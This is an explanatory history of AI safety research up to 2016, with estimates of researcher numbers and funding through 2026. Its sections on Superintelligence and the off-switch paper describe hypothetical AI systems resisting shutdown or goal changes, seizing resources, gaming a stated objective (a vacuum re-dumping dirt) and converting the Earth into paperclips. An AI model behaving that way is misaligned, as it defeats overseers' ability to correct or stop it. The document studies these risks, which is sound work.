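# AI safety research in 2016 and how the field became established

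## What AI safety was and where it came from before 2016

In 2016 a few organisations and perhaps a dozen full-time technical researchers worked explicitly on keeping very capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing a catastrophe. Most AI researchers thought it was too early to consider the problem. Those who did consider it had got their ideas largely from a small American non-profit, a philosophy institute in Oxford and a handful of internet forums.

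AI safety is research meant to prevent severe harm from AI systems. Before 2016, it was concerned above all with future systems far more capable than any that existed at the time. The term is narrower than all work on the harms of AI, which also covers discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs. A central part of AI safety is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, leave open whose intentions should count. They define an aligned system as one that behaves according to the values of some particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The early researchers worried most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

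A robot vacuum cleaner provides a simple example of the alignment problem. Its designer tells it to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can also empty its own dirt container. The best way to follow the instruction is to keep dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again, forever. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) takes this example from a standard textbook and points out that the designer should have asked for a clean floor. The software has no bug and could be mathematically proved to meet its requirement, but nobody can prove that the requirement was the right one, because there is no formal definition of "desirable" behavior to check it against. Much of the early writing on AI safety is about systems that, unlike a vacuum cleaner, their owners could not switch off.

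### Two institutes and two movements

Speculation about such systems is much older than the field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better one, which could do the same. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. For decades nobody did much to follow up on that condition. As late as 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees placed the best-known prophets of runaway machine intelligence at or beyond the visionary fringe. Burden and colleagues think this was reasonable, since the idea had no formal framework or observations to support it.

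The first organisation to take up the problem was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. According to its own history, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to think that giving such a machine humane values would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that. The date of this change is uncertain. Burden and colleagues could not establish it, and *Timeline of AI safety*, a chronology that draws on the institute's tax filings, gives its official purpose up to 2006 as to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The two accounts can both be right, since anyone who means to build a friendly AI has to work out friendliness first.

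Yudkowsky called an AI "Friendly" if its actions on the whole benefit humanity. The term "alignment" came into use more than a decade later. To address whose values the AI should serve, he proposed that it do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever those improved wishes agreed, but he did not settle how much agreement that would take.

Yudkowsky also gained readers through a long series of posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, which he began in 2006. He wrote many of them for *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November of that year. The posts led to a forum, LessWrong. The network around it is known as the rationalist community, made up of people who wanted to think more clearly, by the standards of probability theory and psychology, and who discussed AI risk before most academics did. Meanwhile, the institute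 ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, until Singularity University acquired the conference in December 2012. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with the university, and MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January 2013. From then until about 2018, its research was mostly on mathematical foundations.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, came to the subject through transhumanism, the movement to radically improve human biology and lifespans with technology. By 2001 he was writing about existential risks, including machine intelligence. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the computing entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford University more than £70 million in 2005. A small part of it paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), enough to support a few people for three years.

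The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) worked mainly on subjects other than AI in its first five years. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that he was one of three salaried researchers besides the director, and that the first big project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement. He admits that they sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. AI was one of several topics at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophes, where Yudkowsky was among the speakers. Around 2010, FHI turned towards AI and wound down most of its enhancement work. It held its first conference on AI in January 2011, and hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Sandberg warns that his history is neither complete nor unbiased, but an insider who wanted to flatter FHI would be unlikely to invent five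 years spent mainly on other work.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, also took shape in Oxford, led by Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, and his colleague William MacAskill. Ord had shown that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by several orders of magnitude, so a donor who chooses carelessly can lose 99% of the good the money might have done. Effective altruists who compared catastrophes in the same way favoured problems with very large stakes and hardly anyone working on them. AI fitted that description, and the movement became an early source of money and recruits for AI safety.

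### What *Superintelligence* argued

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks in general. The chapter on AI grew too long, according to Sandberg, and became a separate book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, published in 2014. It set out in one place a chain of reasoning that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others had been developing for a decade.

The argument starts from the possibility of a superintelligence, an intellect far smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Good had argued that one might arrive suddenly because machines could improve machines.

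Bostrom held that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant something like skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He was arguing against the comforting idea that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would also be wise enough to want something worthwhile.

The third step concerns what such a machine would do to achieve its goal. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that nearly every goal gives a system reasons to keep itself running, resist changes to the goal, improve itself and acquire resources. For example, a machine can't achieve its goal, whatever that is, if it has been switched off. Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence.

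Last, nobody knows how to write down a safe goal. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible, which converts the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory and stops anyone from interfering. Asking for less does not obviously help. A machine told to make exactly one million paperclips and then stop can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to keep counting and to turn the planet into equipment for counting. Bostrom called such results perverse instantiation. They are the same kind of mistake the vacuum cleaner made, but made by a far more powerful machine.

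In 2015, Nate Soares of MIRI and three colleagues examined the off switch, a seemingly natural remedy, and found problems however much the machine valued being shut down. If it values shutdown less than its other options, it will resist. If it values shutdown more, it will behave badly enough to make its overseers press the button. If it is indifferent, it has an incentive to take wild risks and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. They used the term "corrigibility" for the property these machines lacked, which is letting overseers correct them.

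This argument assumes that a superintelligence would act as an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that scores every possible outcome and always picks the action with the highest average score. Burden and colleagues observe that humans, the most generally intelligent creatures known, do not obviously work like that, and they leave open whether advanced AI would. Eric Drexler, an engineer at FHI, later argued that a collection of separate AI services could deliver most of the benefits without any goal-seeking agent. If the assumption is wrong, the third step is much weaker, but it is still difficult to say what one wants.

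Not much of this was new to readers of LessWrong. But Oxford University Press had published the book, its author directed an Oxford institute, and newcomers could now find in one volume what had been spread over blog posts and conference papers. Ough also credits Bostrom's skill as a storyteller. *Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* bestseller. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and Sam Altman, who had just taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the risk from AI. Many AI researchers were much less impressed. Burden and colleagues suggest only that the publicity "may have contributed" to the later growth in research and funding. Their caution seems right, because AI itself was also changing in those years.

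### Deep learning

Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program containing a very large number of adjustable values, arranged in layers and loosely inspired by the brain. To train one to tell cats from dogs, engineers show it many labelled examples rather than writing the rule themselves, and a training procedure adjusts the values after each batch to make the answers slightly more accurate. The method was decades old, but hardware became good enough to run it at a useful size only around 2012. Networks then improved sharply at recognising images and learned to play most of a set of Atari video games at human level. Burden and colleagues estimate that the computing power used for leading systems had doubled about every two years until then. For the years just after, they give doubling times of 3.4 months and, from a later dataset, 5.7 months.

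For AI safety this changed the question of timing. FHI had been unusual, Sandberg writes, in thinking that AI might transform the world in the not too distant future, at a time when most mainstream thinkers did not see it as moving very fast. Now there were results to point to, and money: Google bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed at general AI, in January 2014. (Its co-founder Demis Hassabis had spoken at FHI's conference three years earlier.)

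It also made the systems harder to check. A programmer can compare ordinary code with its specification, but a trained network's behaviour depends on millions of values that no one chose. Russell and colleagues note that the mathematical guarantees available for learning systems mostly covered rather unrealistic settings, and even there required prohibitively many examples. Neural networks also did not quite fit the older literature, because Bostrom and MIRI had reasoned about ideal agents with explicit goals, and a neural network has no line of code that states its goal.

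### Russell, Puerto Rico and the open letter

Stuart Russell was harder for critics to dismiss than Bostrom, a philosopher. Russell was a professor of computer science at Berkeley and had written the standard textbook on AI with Peter Norvig of Google. He began to speak publicly about the risk in 2013, before *Superintelligence* came out, on a panel at IJCAI, one of the main international AI conferences. In September 2013 he gave the keynote address at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that FHI hosted in Oxford. In April 2014 he published an article for general readers with co-authors including the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. They argued that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it.

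Tegmark, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that began work in 2014. Over the first weekend of January 2015, FLI brought AI researchers together in San Juan, Puerto Rico, with economists, lawyers and people already worried about catastrophe. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped pay for the meeting. The organisers barred journalists and forbade participants to share one another's remarks without permission. According to the LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI*, they did not make the meeting public until it was over.

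The main achievement of the 2015 Puerto Rico conference was its guest list. Russell, Norvig and all three founders of DeepMind sat on the scientific organising committee. The caption to the group photograph in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) names nearly eighty people, only about ten of them staff of MIRI or FHI. Bostrom and Musk spoke in a session on whether the intelligence explosion was "science or fiction", with Yudkowsky and DeepMind's Shane Legg on the panel; other sessions covered jobs, liability law and when human-level AI might arrive. Some of the least famous guests became important later. The participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* include the doctoral students Paul Christiano, Viktoriya Krakovna and Owain Evans, and Howie Lempel, who was investigating catastrophic risks for the Open Philanthropy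 Project, then a small grant-making venture tied to effective altruism.

The meeting produced an open letter, and Galef (2015) announced its first signatures on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known names in deep learning, are not in the photograph, but all three signed the letter, as did the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society. *AI Magazine* reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that winter, with an editor's note that put the total at nearly 7,000 signatures. Artists, filmmakers and journalists were among the signatories, so the total does not measure opinion among AI researchers.

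The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is four paragraphs long and mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence. Its signatories agreed that AI was progressing steadily, that research on making it robust and beneficial was "important and timely", and that there were concrete things to work on now. A researcher who cared only about safer cars could have signed it, so a signature is not evidence that the signatory feared extinction.

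The specifics were in an attached document by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), then executive director of a Cambridge sister institute of FHI, describes it as a result of the conference. Roughly the first half covers near-term issues, including forecasts of which jobs machines would take over, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. It also sets out research for computer scientists under four headings, all of which are used again in the second half, on systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

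| Heading | The engineer's question | Near-term work | Long-term work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Prove that a self-driving car's software meets its formal requirements | Prove the same of a system that modifies itself |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Find requirements that lead to unwanted behaviour | Have systems learn human values |
| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Defend against cyber-attacks | Contain a system that may itself misbehave |
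| Control | I built it wrong; can I fix it? | Hand control safely between car and driver | Design systems that do not resist shutdown |

Some of the long-term problems came from MIRI's research. A machine that designs its own successor would ideally prove that the successor is trustworthy, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem blocks the obvious method, since a powerful formal system cannot prove that another of the same strength is trustworthy without being inconsistent itself. Other problems were closer to ordinary machine learning. Programmers could not hope to write out human values in full, just as they could not write a whole body of law as a formula, because law relies on people to apply it sensibly. Russell and colleagues therefore suggested inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what a person wants by watching what the person does.

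They also had to justify spending money on research into machines that might never exist. They argued that the chance of such machines being built needed only to be more than negligible, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance, and that few experts could confidently call it negligible. Experts had been wrong before, as when Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction. The argument supports only a modest budget, which was all they asked for, and does not show that the research would work. They quoted an AAAI panel of 2008–09 that had been sceptical of an intelligence explosion but had still wanted more research, and they objected to the label "anti-AI", which they had already attracted by raising their concerns. By the end of the year FLI had made its first grants for this kind of work, and Musk and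 Altman had backed a new laboratory, OpenAI.

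## Counts of people and money, 2014 to 2025

The usual figures for the size of AI safety in 2016 come from a blog post, Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which adds up the field's spending in each year from 2014 to 2016 and forecasts spending for 2017. The Centre for Effective Altruism published the post first, and AI Impacts, a small research group, then ran it as a guest post. FLI paid for the project, although its own grants were part of the spending he measured.

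### Spending up to 2016

Farquhar counted the budgets of organisations that were explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. He included an organisation if it described itself that way or if people in the field named it to him. If AI safety was only part of an organisation's work, he counted a share of its budget based on its projects. He left out people who worked on near-term AI policy, or on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons.

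Farquhar's count was much narrower than the Puerto Rico research agenda. He would not have counted any spending on the agenda's near-term work, such as proving that a self-driving car's software meets its requirements. He accepted that some of this mainstream research might prove relevant, but found it hard to judge which parts, or to get budget figures for them.

He also tried to count money in the year people did the work, rather than the year a funder announced the grant. FLI awarded its first grants in 2015, but universities usually take months to process grant money. He therefore assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their grants in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. His estimates, in millions of dollars, were as follows.

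| Type of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, in universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical, in companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical, in non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| AI strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Outreach | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Training in rationality | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | no figure |
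| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

At the time, "AI strategy" meant non-technical work on how society should handle advanced AI. In 2014 two organisations, MIRI and FHI, did almost all the work counted in the table. Spending roughly doubled in each of the next two years. Most of the increase in 2015 came from MIRI's growth and the first company researchers. Most of the increase in 2016 came from further hiring by companies and from FLI's grants, which supported many small technical projects.

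The estimates are rough, and some of them conflict. Farquhar writes that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but his table shows growth of 61%. He also gives two totals for 2017, $9.1 million in the table and $10.5 million in a chart. Most of the difference is $1 million in assumed spending by the Center for Applied Rationality, which he included only in the chart. This non-profit taught reasoning skills and had close ties to the AI safety community. It spent $920,000 in 2015, and counting all of that as AI safety spending would have raised his total for that year by 28%.

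Company spending is the softest part of the table. Farquhar had no company accounts to work from. He talked to some of the companies' researchers, and to others outside, about how much time people were spending on AI safety, and then charged $300,000 a year for each full-time researcher, including overheads and computing. Salaries in industry were so high that a researcher who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much in his model, even if the research stayed the same. Several researchers did leave MIRI, FHI and FLI for DeepMind and OpenAI, so the field's spending grew faster than its output probably did. (He added in a footnote that the same researcher might conceivably be worth ten times as much at DeepMind.)

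### Researchers at the end of 2016

Farquhar's post also has the best contemporary figures for staff. MIRI was the largest technical group, with seven research fellows at the end of 2016 and a budget of $1.75 million, as much as the entire field had spent two years earlier. DeepMind was probably second, with three to four full-time equivalents (FTEs), a measure that counts part-time work as a fraction of a full-time job. Farquhar put OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's other deep learning group, at 0.5 to 1.5 FTEs, but did not make clear whether he meant each of them or both together. He based the company figures on what he had heard about hiring, and DeepMind had not confirmed its own.

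These add up to between 10.5 and 14 people, which is the basis for the estimate that the field had perhaps a dozen full-time technical researchers.

The spending estimate for 2016 is probably somewhat too high, though not by enough to change the general picture. At $300,000 per person, the $1.6 million listed for companies would have paid for about five full-time researchers, which is within the range of 3.5 to 7 implied by the staff figures. But the staff figures are for the end of the year, and Farquhar notes that most of DeepMind's new researchers had only just arrived, so the company would have paid them for only part of 2016. If the companies had on average half as many safety researchers over the year as at the end of it, they spent about $0.8 million and the field as a whole about $5.8 million. Total spending would still have risen by three-quarters in a year.

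The dozen also leaves out the university researchers with FLI grants, because Farquhar gives their spending but no headcount. MIRI's budget, including its other costs, came to $250,000 per research fellow. At that rate, the $1.22 million spent in universities would have paid for about five more full-time researchers. Doctoral students cost much less, so there could easily have been twice as many. FHI also had a few technical people. A generous count by Farquhar's rule of everyone doing technical work might therefore reach 25 or 30.

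He also writes that more than 50 organisations had explicit AI safety programmes in 2016, but many of them were academics with small FLI grants. Subtracting MIRI's budget, the companies' spending and all spending on strategy, which had only one large centre, at FHI, leaves about $1.7 million for more than forty organisations. That is about $40,000 each, less than the cost of one full-time researcher. The post does not list the 50, so nobody can check how many of them did much work.

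Machine learning was a much larger field than AI safety. Its leading conference, then called NIPS and now NeurIPS, met in Barcelona in December 2016. Henry (2016), in *NeurIPS 2016*, reported a record attendance of over 6,000, almost twice that of the year before. RBC Borealis, a bank's research laboratory that helped sponsor the meeting, reported over 5,000. The higher figure fits better with Synced's *A Statistical Tour of NIPS 2017* (2017), which gives over 8,000 for the following year, a rise of about 2,000. About 500 people attended the 2016 conference for each full-time technical researcher in AI safety. Some of them were students or recruiters, and many machine learning researchers did not attend, so the ratio is only an order-of-magnitude estimate of the fields' relative sizes.

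### Counts between 2017 and 2022

For several years after Farquhar's post, people mostly guessed at the number of AI safety researchers. Stephen McAleese collected these guesses in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022). Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, put the number of technical researchers at about 30 in 2017 and about 100 in 2022. A Vox article gave a figure of about 50 people working full-time on technical AI safety in 2020, and a presentation gave fewer than 100 in 2021. Other estimates for 2022 ranged from 100 to 200.

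McAleese went through the field one organisation at a time and estimated that it had about 300 full-time technical researchers and 100 non-technical ones. He checked staff pages and LinkedIn, asked people who worked at the organisations, and collected the names on published papers and posts. His definition was similar to Farquhar's, since he counted work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI and left out problems such as bias or the safety of self-driving cars.

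McAleese made his count openly and conscientiously, and changed many of the entries when readers objected. A few comments were enough to double the figures for DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the best-known laboratories, from 5 to 10 each. He had credited two organisations with 15 non-technical researchers between them, and removed both after a reader pointed out that they had none working full-time. The same reader thought that the non-technical total should be about 55. McAleese had also counted people as independent researchers because they posted on a specialist forum, but another reader noticed that many of them had jobs at organisations already on his list. He then looked up the forum's authors by hand and found about 80 who belonged to none of his listed groups, more than a quarter of his technical total.

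80,000 Hours tried to solve this problem by combining three methods. For technical researchers in 2022, a public database of people in the field gave an average estimate of 196 FTEs. McAleese's list, slightly rearranged, gave 267. A third method, which also counted a share of relevant academic work, gave 580. The charity took a geometric mean and published a total of about 400 people, three-quarters of them technical, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. Its previous estimate was 300, and it attributed the change to better estimation rather than an increase in researchers.

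The highest of these estimates is three times the lowest, mainly because university researchers were counted differently. Many people in AI safety consider research on why neural networks fail on unusual inputs useful, but a professor who does it may never have thought about human extinction. The database was also poor. One of McAleese's readers found that it omitted several well-known organisations, including the Alignment Research Center, a leading theoretical group.

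Comparisons with the rest of AI depend just as much on definitions. Todd compared his figure of 100 safety researchers with more than 100,000 people working to make AI more capable. McAleese thought the second number was far too high because he would count only researchers who advance the state of the art.

### The 2025 count

McAleese repeated the exercise with a longer list in September 2025. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he estimated that about 600 FTEs were working on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work. The technical list has about 70 organisations, a few of which have closed. The largest is the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50 technical FTEs, followed by Anthropic with 40. Nearly four-fifths of the current technical staff work at organisations that he dates to 2021 or later.

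He found organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, and then visited their websites himself. He estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and publications, and describes the final figure for each organisation as an intuitive guess. The largest technical categories were miscellaneous research, the safety of large language models, and interpretability, the study of what is happening inside a neural network.

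A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016, objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations. Many academics work on the subject without using the label or belonging to such an organisation, and the list had few Chinese groups. The researcher also corrected CHAI's own entry from McAleese's 10 technical FTEs to about 18. McAleese agreed that he was using staff at these organisations as a proxy for the size of the field.

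Other readers thought his numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too small. One put DeepMind's safety team at over 40 people, while he had counted 30. He replied that he had tried to include only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and might have missed some because the companies were growing quickly.

The non-technical count, by contrast, is probably too high. McAleese counted 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that also works on ethics and the humanities. One of its researchers replied that perhaps a quarter of that work concerned the governance of very advanced AI, and expected similar overcounting at other broad institutes. McAleese also counted 50 FTEs at the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, whose officials work on AI regulation. Farquhar's rule would have excluded some of that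 work. The apparent rise from 100 non-technical FTEs in 2022 to 500 in 2025 therefore reflects both real growth and a broader definition of who counts.

### Why the 2025 list is a poor guide to 2016

McAleese also used his list to draw graphs going back to 2010. He fitted exponential curves to them and reported that the number of technical organisations had grown by 24% a year and the number of technical FTEs by 21%. The FTE rate assumes that each organisation had its most recent staff count in every year since its founding.

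McAleese lists 30 safety researchers at DeepMind and dates it from 2010, so his graph includes 30 people there every year from 2010. Farquhar found three or four safety researchers there at the end of 2016. The ten organisations on McAleese's list that he dates to 2016 or earlier have 108 technical full-time equivalents in total.

| Organisation | Farquhar's figure for the end of 2016 | McAleese's figure, applied to 2016 |
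|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 7 | 10 |
| DeepMind | 3 to 4 | 30 |
| OpenAI | 0.5 to 1.5 (possibly shared with Google Brain) | 15 |
| FHI | none given | 10 |
| Six others, including CHAI | none given | 43 |
| Total | 10.5 to 14 | 108 |

Some of the founding dates are also doubtful. The list includes research groups led by Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger from 2016, with 24 FTEs between them, but both men were still graduate students that year and did not lead research groups.

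One reader remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI in 2015, compared with about 50 on McAleese's graph. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and suggested that a better model would start each organisation with one person and add staff steadily, roughly as his 2022 model had done. Another reader pointed out that the 2022 model gave fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, while the new one gives more than 100. Neither model uses staff figures from 2016.

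The same reader suspected that the count for 2025 was also too low, perhaps by 50 to 100%, because each new version had found more people in earlier years. McAleese attributed the revision to the longer list and the change of model. Of these, only the longer list supports the reader's suspicion, because the change of model altered the assumption about past years, which does not affect the number for 2025. Another sign that the count may be low is that McAleese found 604 technical FTEs in 2025, while his 2022 curve had projected 484, although some of the difference must be real growth.

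Overstating the 2016 headcount makes the growth rate since then too low. Going from 108 FTEs in 2016 to 604 in 2025 takes growth of 21% a year, the rate McAleese reports. Starting from Farquhar's count of a dozen, it takes about 55%. Farquhar and McAleese counted by slightly different rules, and Farquhar left out universities, but even doubling his figure to 24 gives 43%. One reader of the 2025 post worried that research on making AI more capable was growing faster than safety research, at 30 to 40% a year against 21%. By the figures recorded at the time, safety research grew faster than 40% a year, though from a tiny base.

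### Safety staff at the companies in 2026

The leading AI companies do not publish how many people they have working on safety. In March 2026 Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked them, and they declined to tell her. She then turned to Glass.ai, a London firm that gathers business data from the web. It identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of her column. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees in total, so about 3.4% worked on safety.

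McAleese counted only 85 technical FTEs at the first three of these companies and none at xAI. At Anthropic alone, Glass.ai found 119 people and he found 40. Most of the difference must come from how each count defined the field, though hiring in the months between them might explain a little. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for anyone whose work made AI safe or trustworthy, including people who secured the systems or tried to prevent chatbots from harming users' mental health. It also included outsiders who reported software flaws for a reward, and fellows on temporary contracts. Hardly any of these people would have been in Farquhar's field, which was about superintelligence.

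Despite the wide definition, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low. Anthropic argued that safety was part of all its key teams' work and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose daily job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. Anthropic may be right, and web searches are bound to miss people, but none of the companies offered a better number, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Olson took the secrecy as a sign that safety might not be the priority the companies say it is.

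### Money after 2016

Grants are easier to count than people, because many funders publish them. McAleese counted $111 million from the main sources in 2024. Open Philanthropy gave $64 million of it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, gave $13 million. The US National Science Foundation and a one-off OpenAI grant programme contributed about $10 million each.

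Excluding company spending, Farquhar's total for 2016 was about $5 million, so grants in 2024 were about 22 times as large. The comparison is loose, because Farquhar counted what organisations spent and McAleese counted what funders gave, and neither adjusted for inflation. McAleese also counted some money twice, because Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of the National Science Foundation's $20 million programme and regularly donates to another fund on his list.

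The $111 million leaves out the companies' own research. McAleese separately estimated that four companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, spent $32 million a year on it, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He multiplied the size of each safety team by an average salary and doubled that to cover other costs. Farquhar had used much the same method, and in both estimates any error in the headcount causes a proportional error in the spending figure. One reader had forecast $189 million for 2024, but that included $30 million for the companies and $20 million from the British government, neither of which was in McAleese's final table.

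The figures for 2025 are much larger. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a regularly updated list of funders, puts giving by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) at $400 million. It lists $60 million from the philanthropic adviser Longview Philanthropy, $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $30 million from a newer funder called Macroscopic. Two smaller funders bring the total to about $540 million.

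Some of the apparent fivefold increase in funding in a year is surely real, but the two totals were compiled too differently to show how much. McAleese selected individual grants for 2024. The $400 million, according to a footnote in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, is the sum of the public grants from two of Coefficient's funds. One is for AI, but the other covers global catastrophic risks in general, so it may include grants for work on pandemics or nuclear war. According to the footnote, Coefficient also makes grants it does not publish, and nobody outside Coefficient knows how many of those were for AI safety.

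The bulletin's list of expected giving for 2026 adds up to nearly $1.8 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025. The $1 billion would be large even for Coefficient, which has given about $7 billion to all causes since 2014, according to the technology news site TNW.

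## What AI researchers said and answered in surveys

Most AI researchers in 2016 were not involved in the small field of AI safety. Evidence of what they thought of it comes from recollections, press interviews and, starting in the summer of 2016, surveys.

### Montreal, 2013 to 2016

David Krueger, who later led a research group on AI safety, arrived at the University of Montreal in 2013 for a master's degree in deep learning, with Yoshua Bengio as one of his supervisors. He had gone into AI largely because he feared it would lead to human extinction. In recollections published about a decade later, he wrote that he had expected the experts to have good reasons not to worry, to be looking forward to machines replacing people, or never to have considered the matter. Mostly, they had never considered it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger answered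 that it would eat the earth, and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

After *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Krueger's colleagues could no longer ignore the subject. Krueger thinks they engaged with it only because they felt a need to defend themselves in public. Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play down the danger. He told his group's mailing list about the appearance and included a popular-science article that criticised FLI's open letter. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. He wrote that the research agenda attached to the letter lacked urgency, probably on purpose, to win wider support, and he pointed his colleagues to its passage on systems that would avoid being switched off. The thread drew 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. From conversations around the same time, Krueger best remembers Bengio's argument that whales have bigger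 brains than humans but are not superintelligent.

By 2016 most of the open mockery had stopped, and Krueger calls what followed the era of the "respectful response". He credits part of the change to the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and to a first workshop at a leading conference. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that this was cool and describe their own work on computer vision. If he asked whether they worried about it themselves, they said not really. Bengio had moved from calling the concern nonsense to calling it valid and worth a few people's time, although he thought other problems were more pressing. Stuart Russell's support helped less than one might expect because Krueger's colleagues dismissed Russell as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before machine learning.

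Krueger reprints his first message to the mailing list, so there is little doubt about what he argued, and anyone with the archive could count the replies. But he does not reprint Bengio's eleven messages, and the remark about whales rests on his memory of a conversation. He admits that he does not remember the evening over drinks very well, and he says openly that he thinks his opponents argued badly. The reprinted message also fits poorly with his story that virtually everyone was calling him crazy, because in it he told his colleagues that the study of risks from very advanced AI was quickly becoming a reputable scientific field. Montreal was also only one laboratory, and its members, who had just seen their method succeed after years of neglect, had little wish to hear that this might be bad news.

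### What prominent researchers said in public

Statements from the time support Krueger on the main point. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Bengio told *Popular Science* in January 2015 that journalists and some scientists were spreading a fear out of all proportion to reality, and that researchers could not yet build a machine with the intelligence of a mouse. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, said around the same time that most people who worried about a superintelligence removing its own safeguards were not AI researchers, or even computer scientists.

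Ng and Bengio were arguing about timing. Neither said why a machine much more capable than people would be safe if someone built one. Bengio and LeCun also didn't contradict themselves by signing the open letter that January, since signing it meant agreeing to so little.

Krueger's memory that Geoffrey Hinton, too, downplayed the risk is only partly right. In a *New Yorker* article of November 2015, Hinton said he did not expect AI of the kind Bostrom described before 2070. But he also thought political systems would use it to terrorise people, and he admitted that he carried on with his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

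### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed ordinary researchers, whereas journalists tend to quote famous people and Krueger knew mainly his own circle. The survey went to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, the two main machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The invitation offered payment and did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views would not be the only ones to reply.

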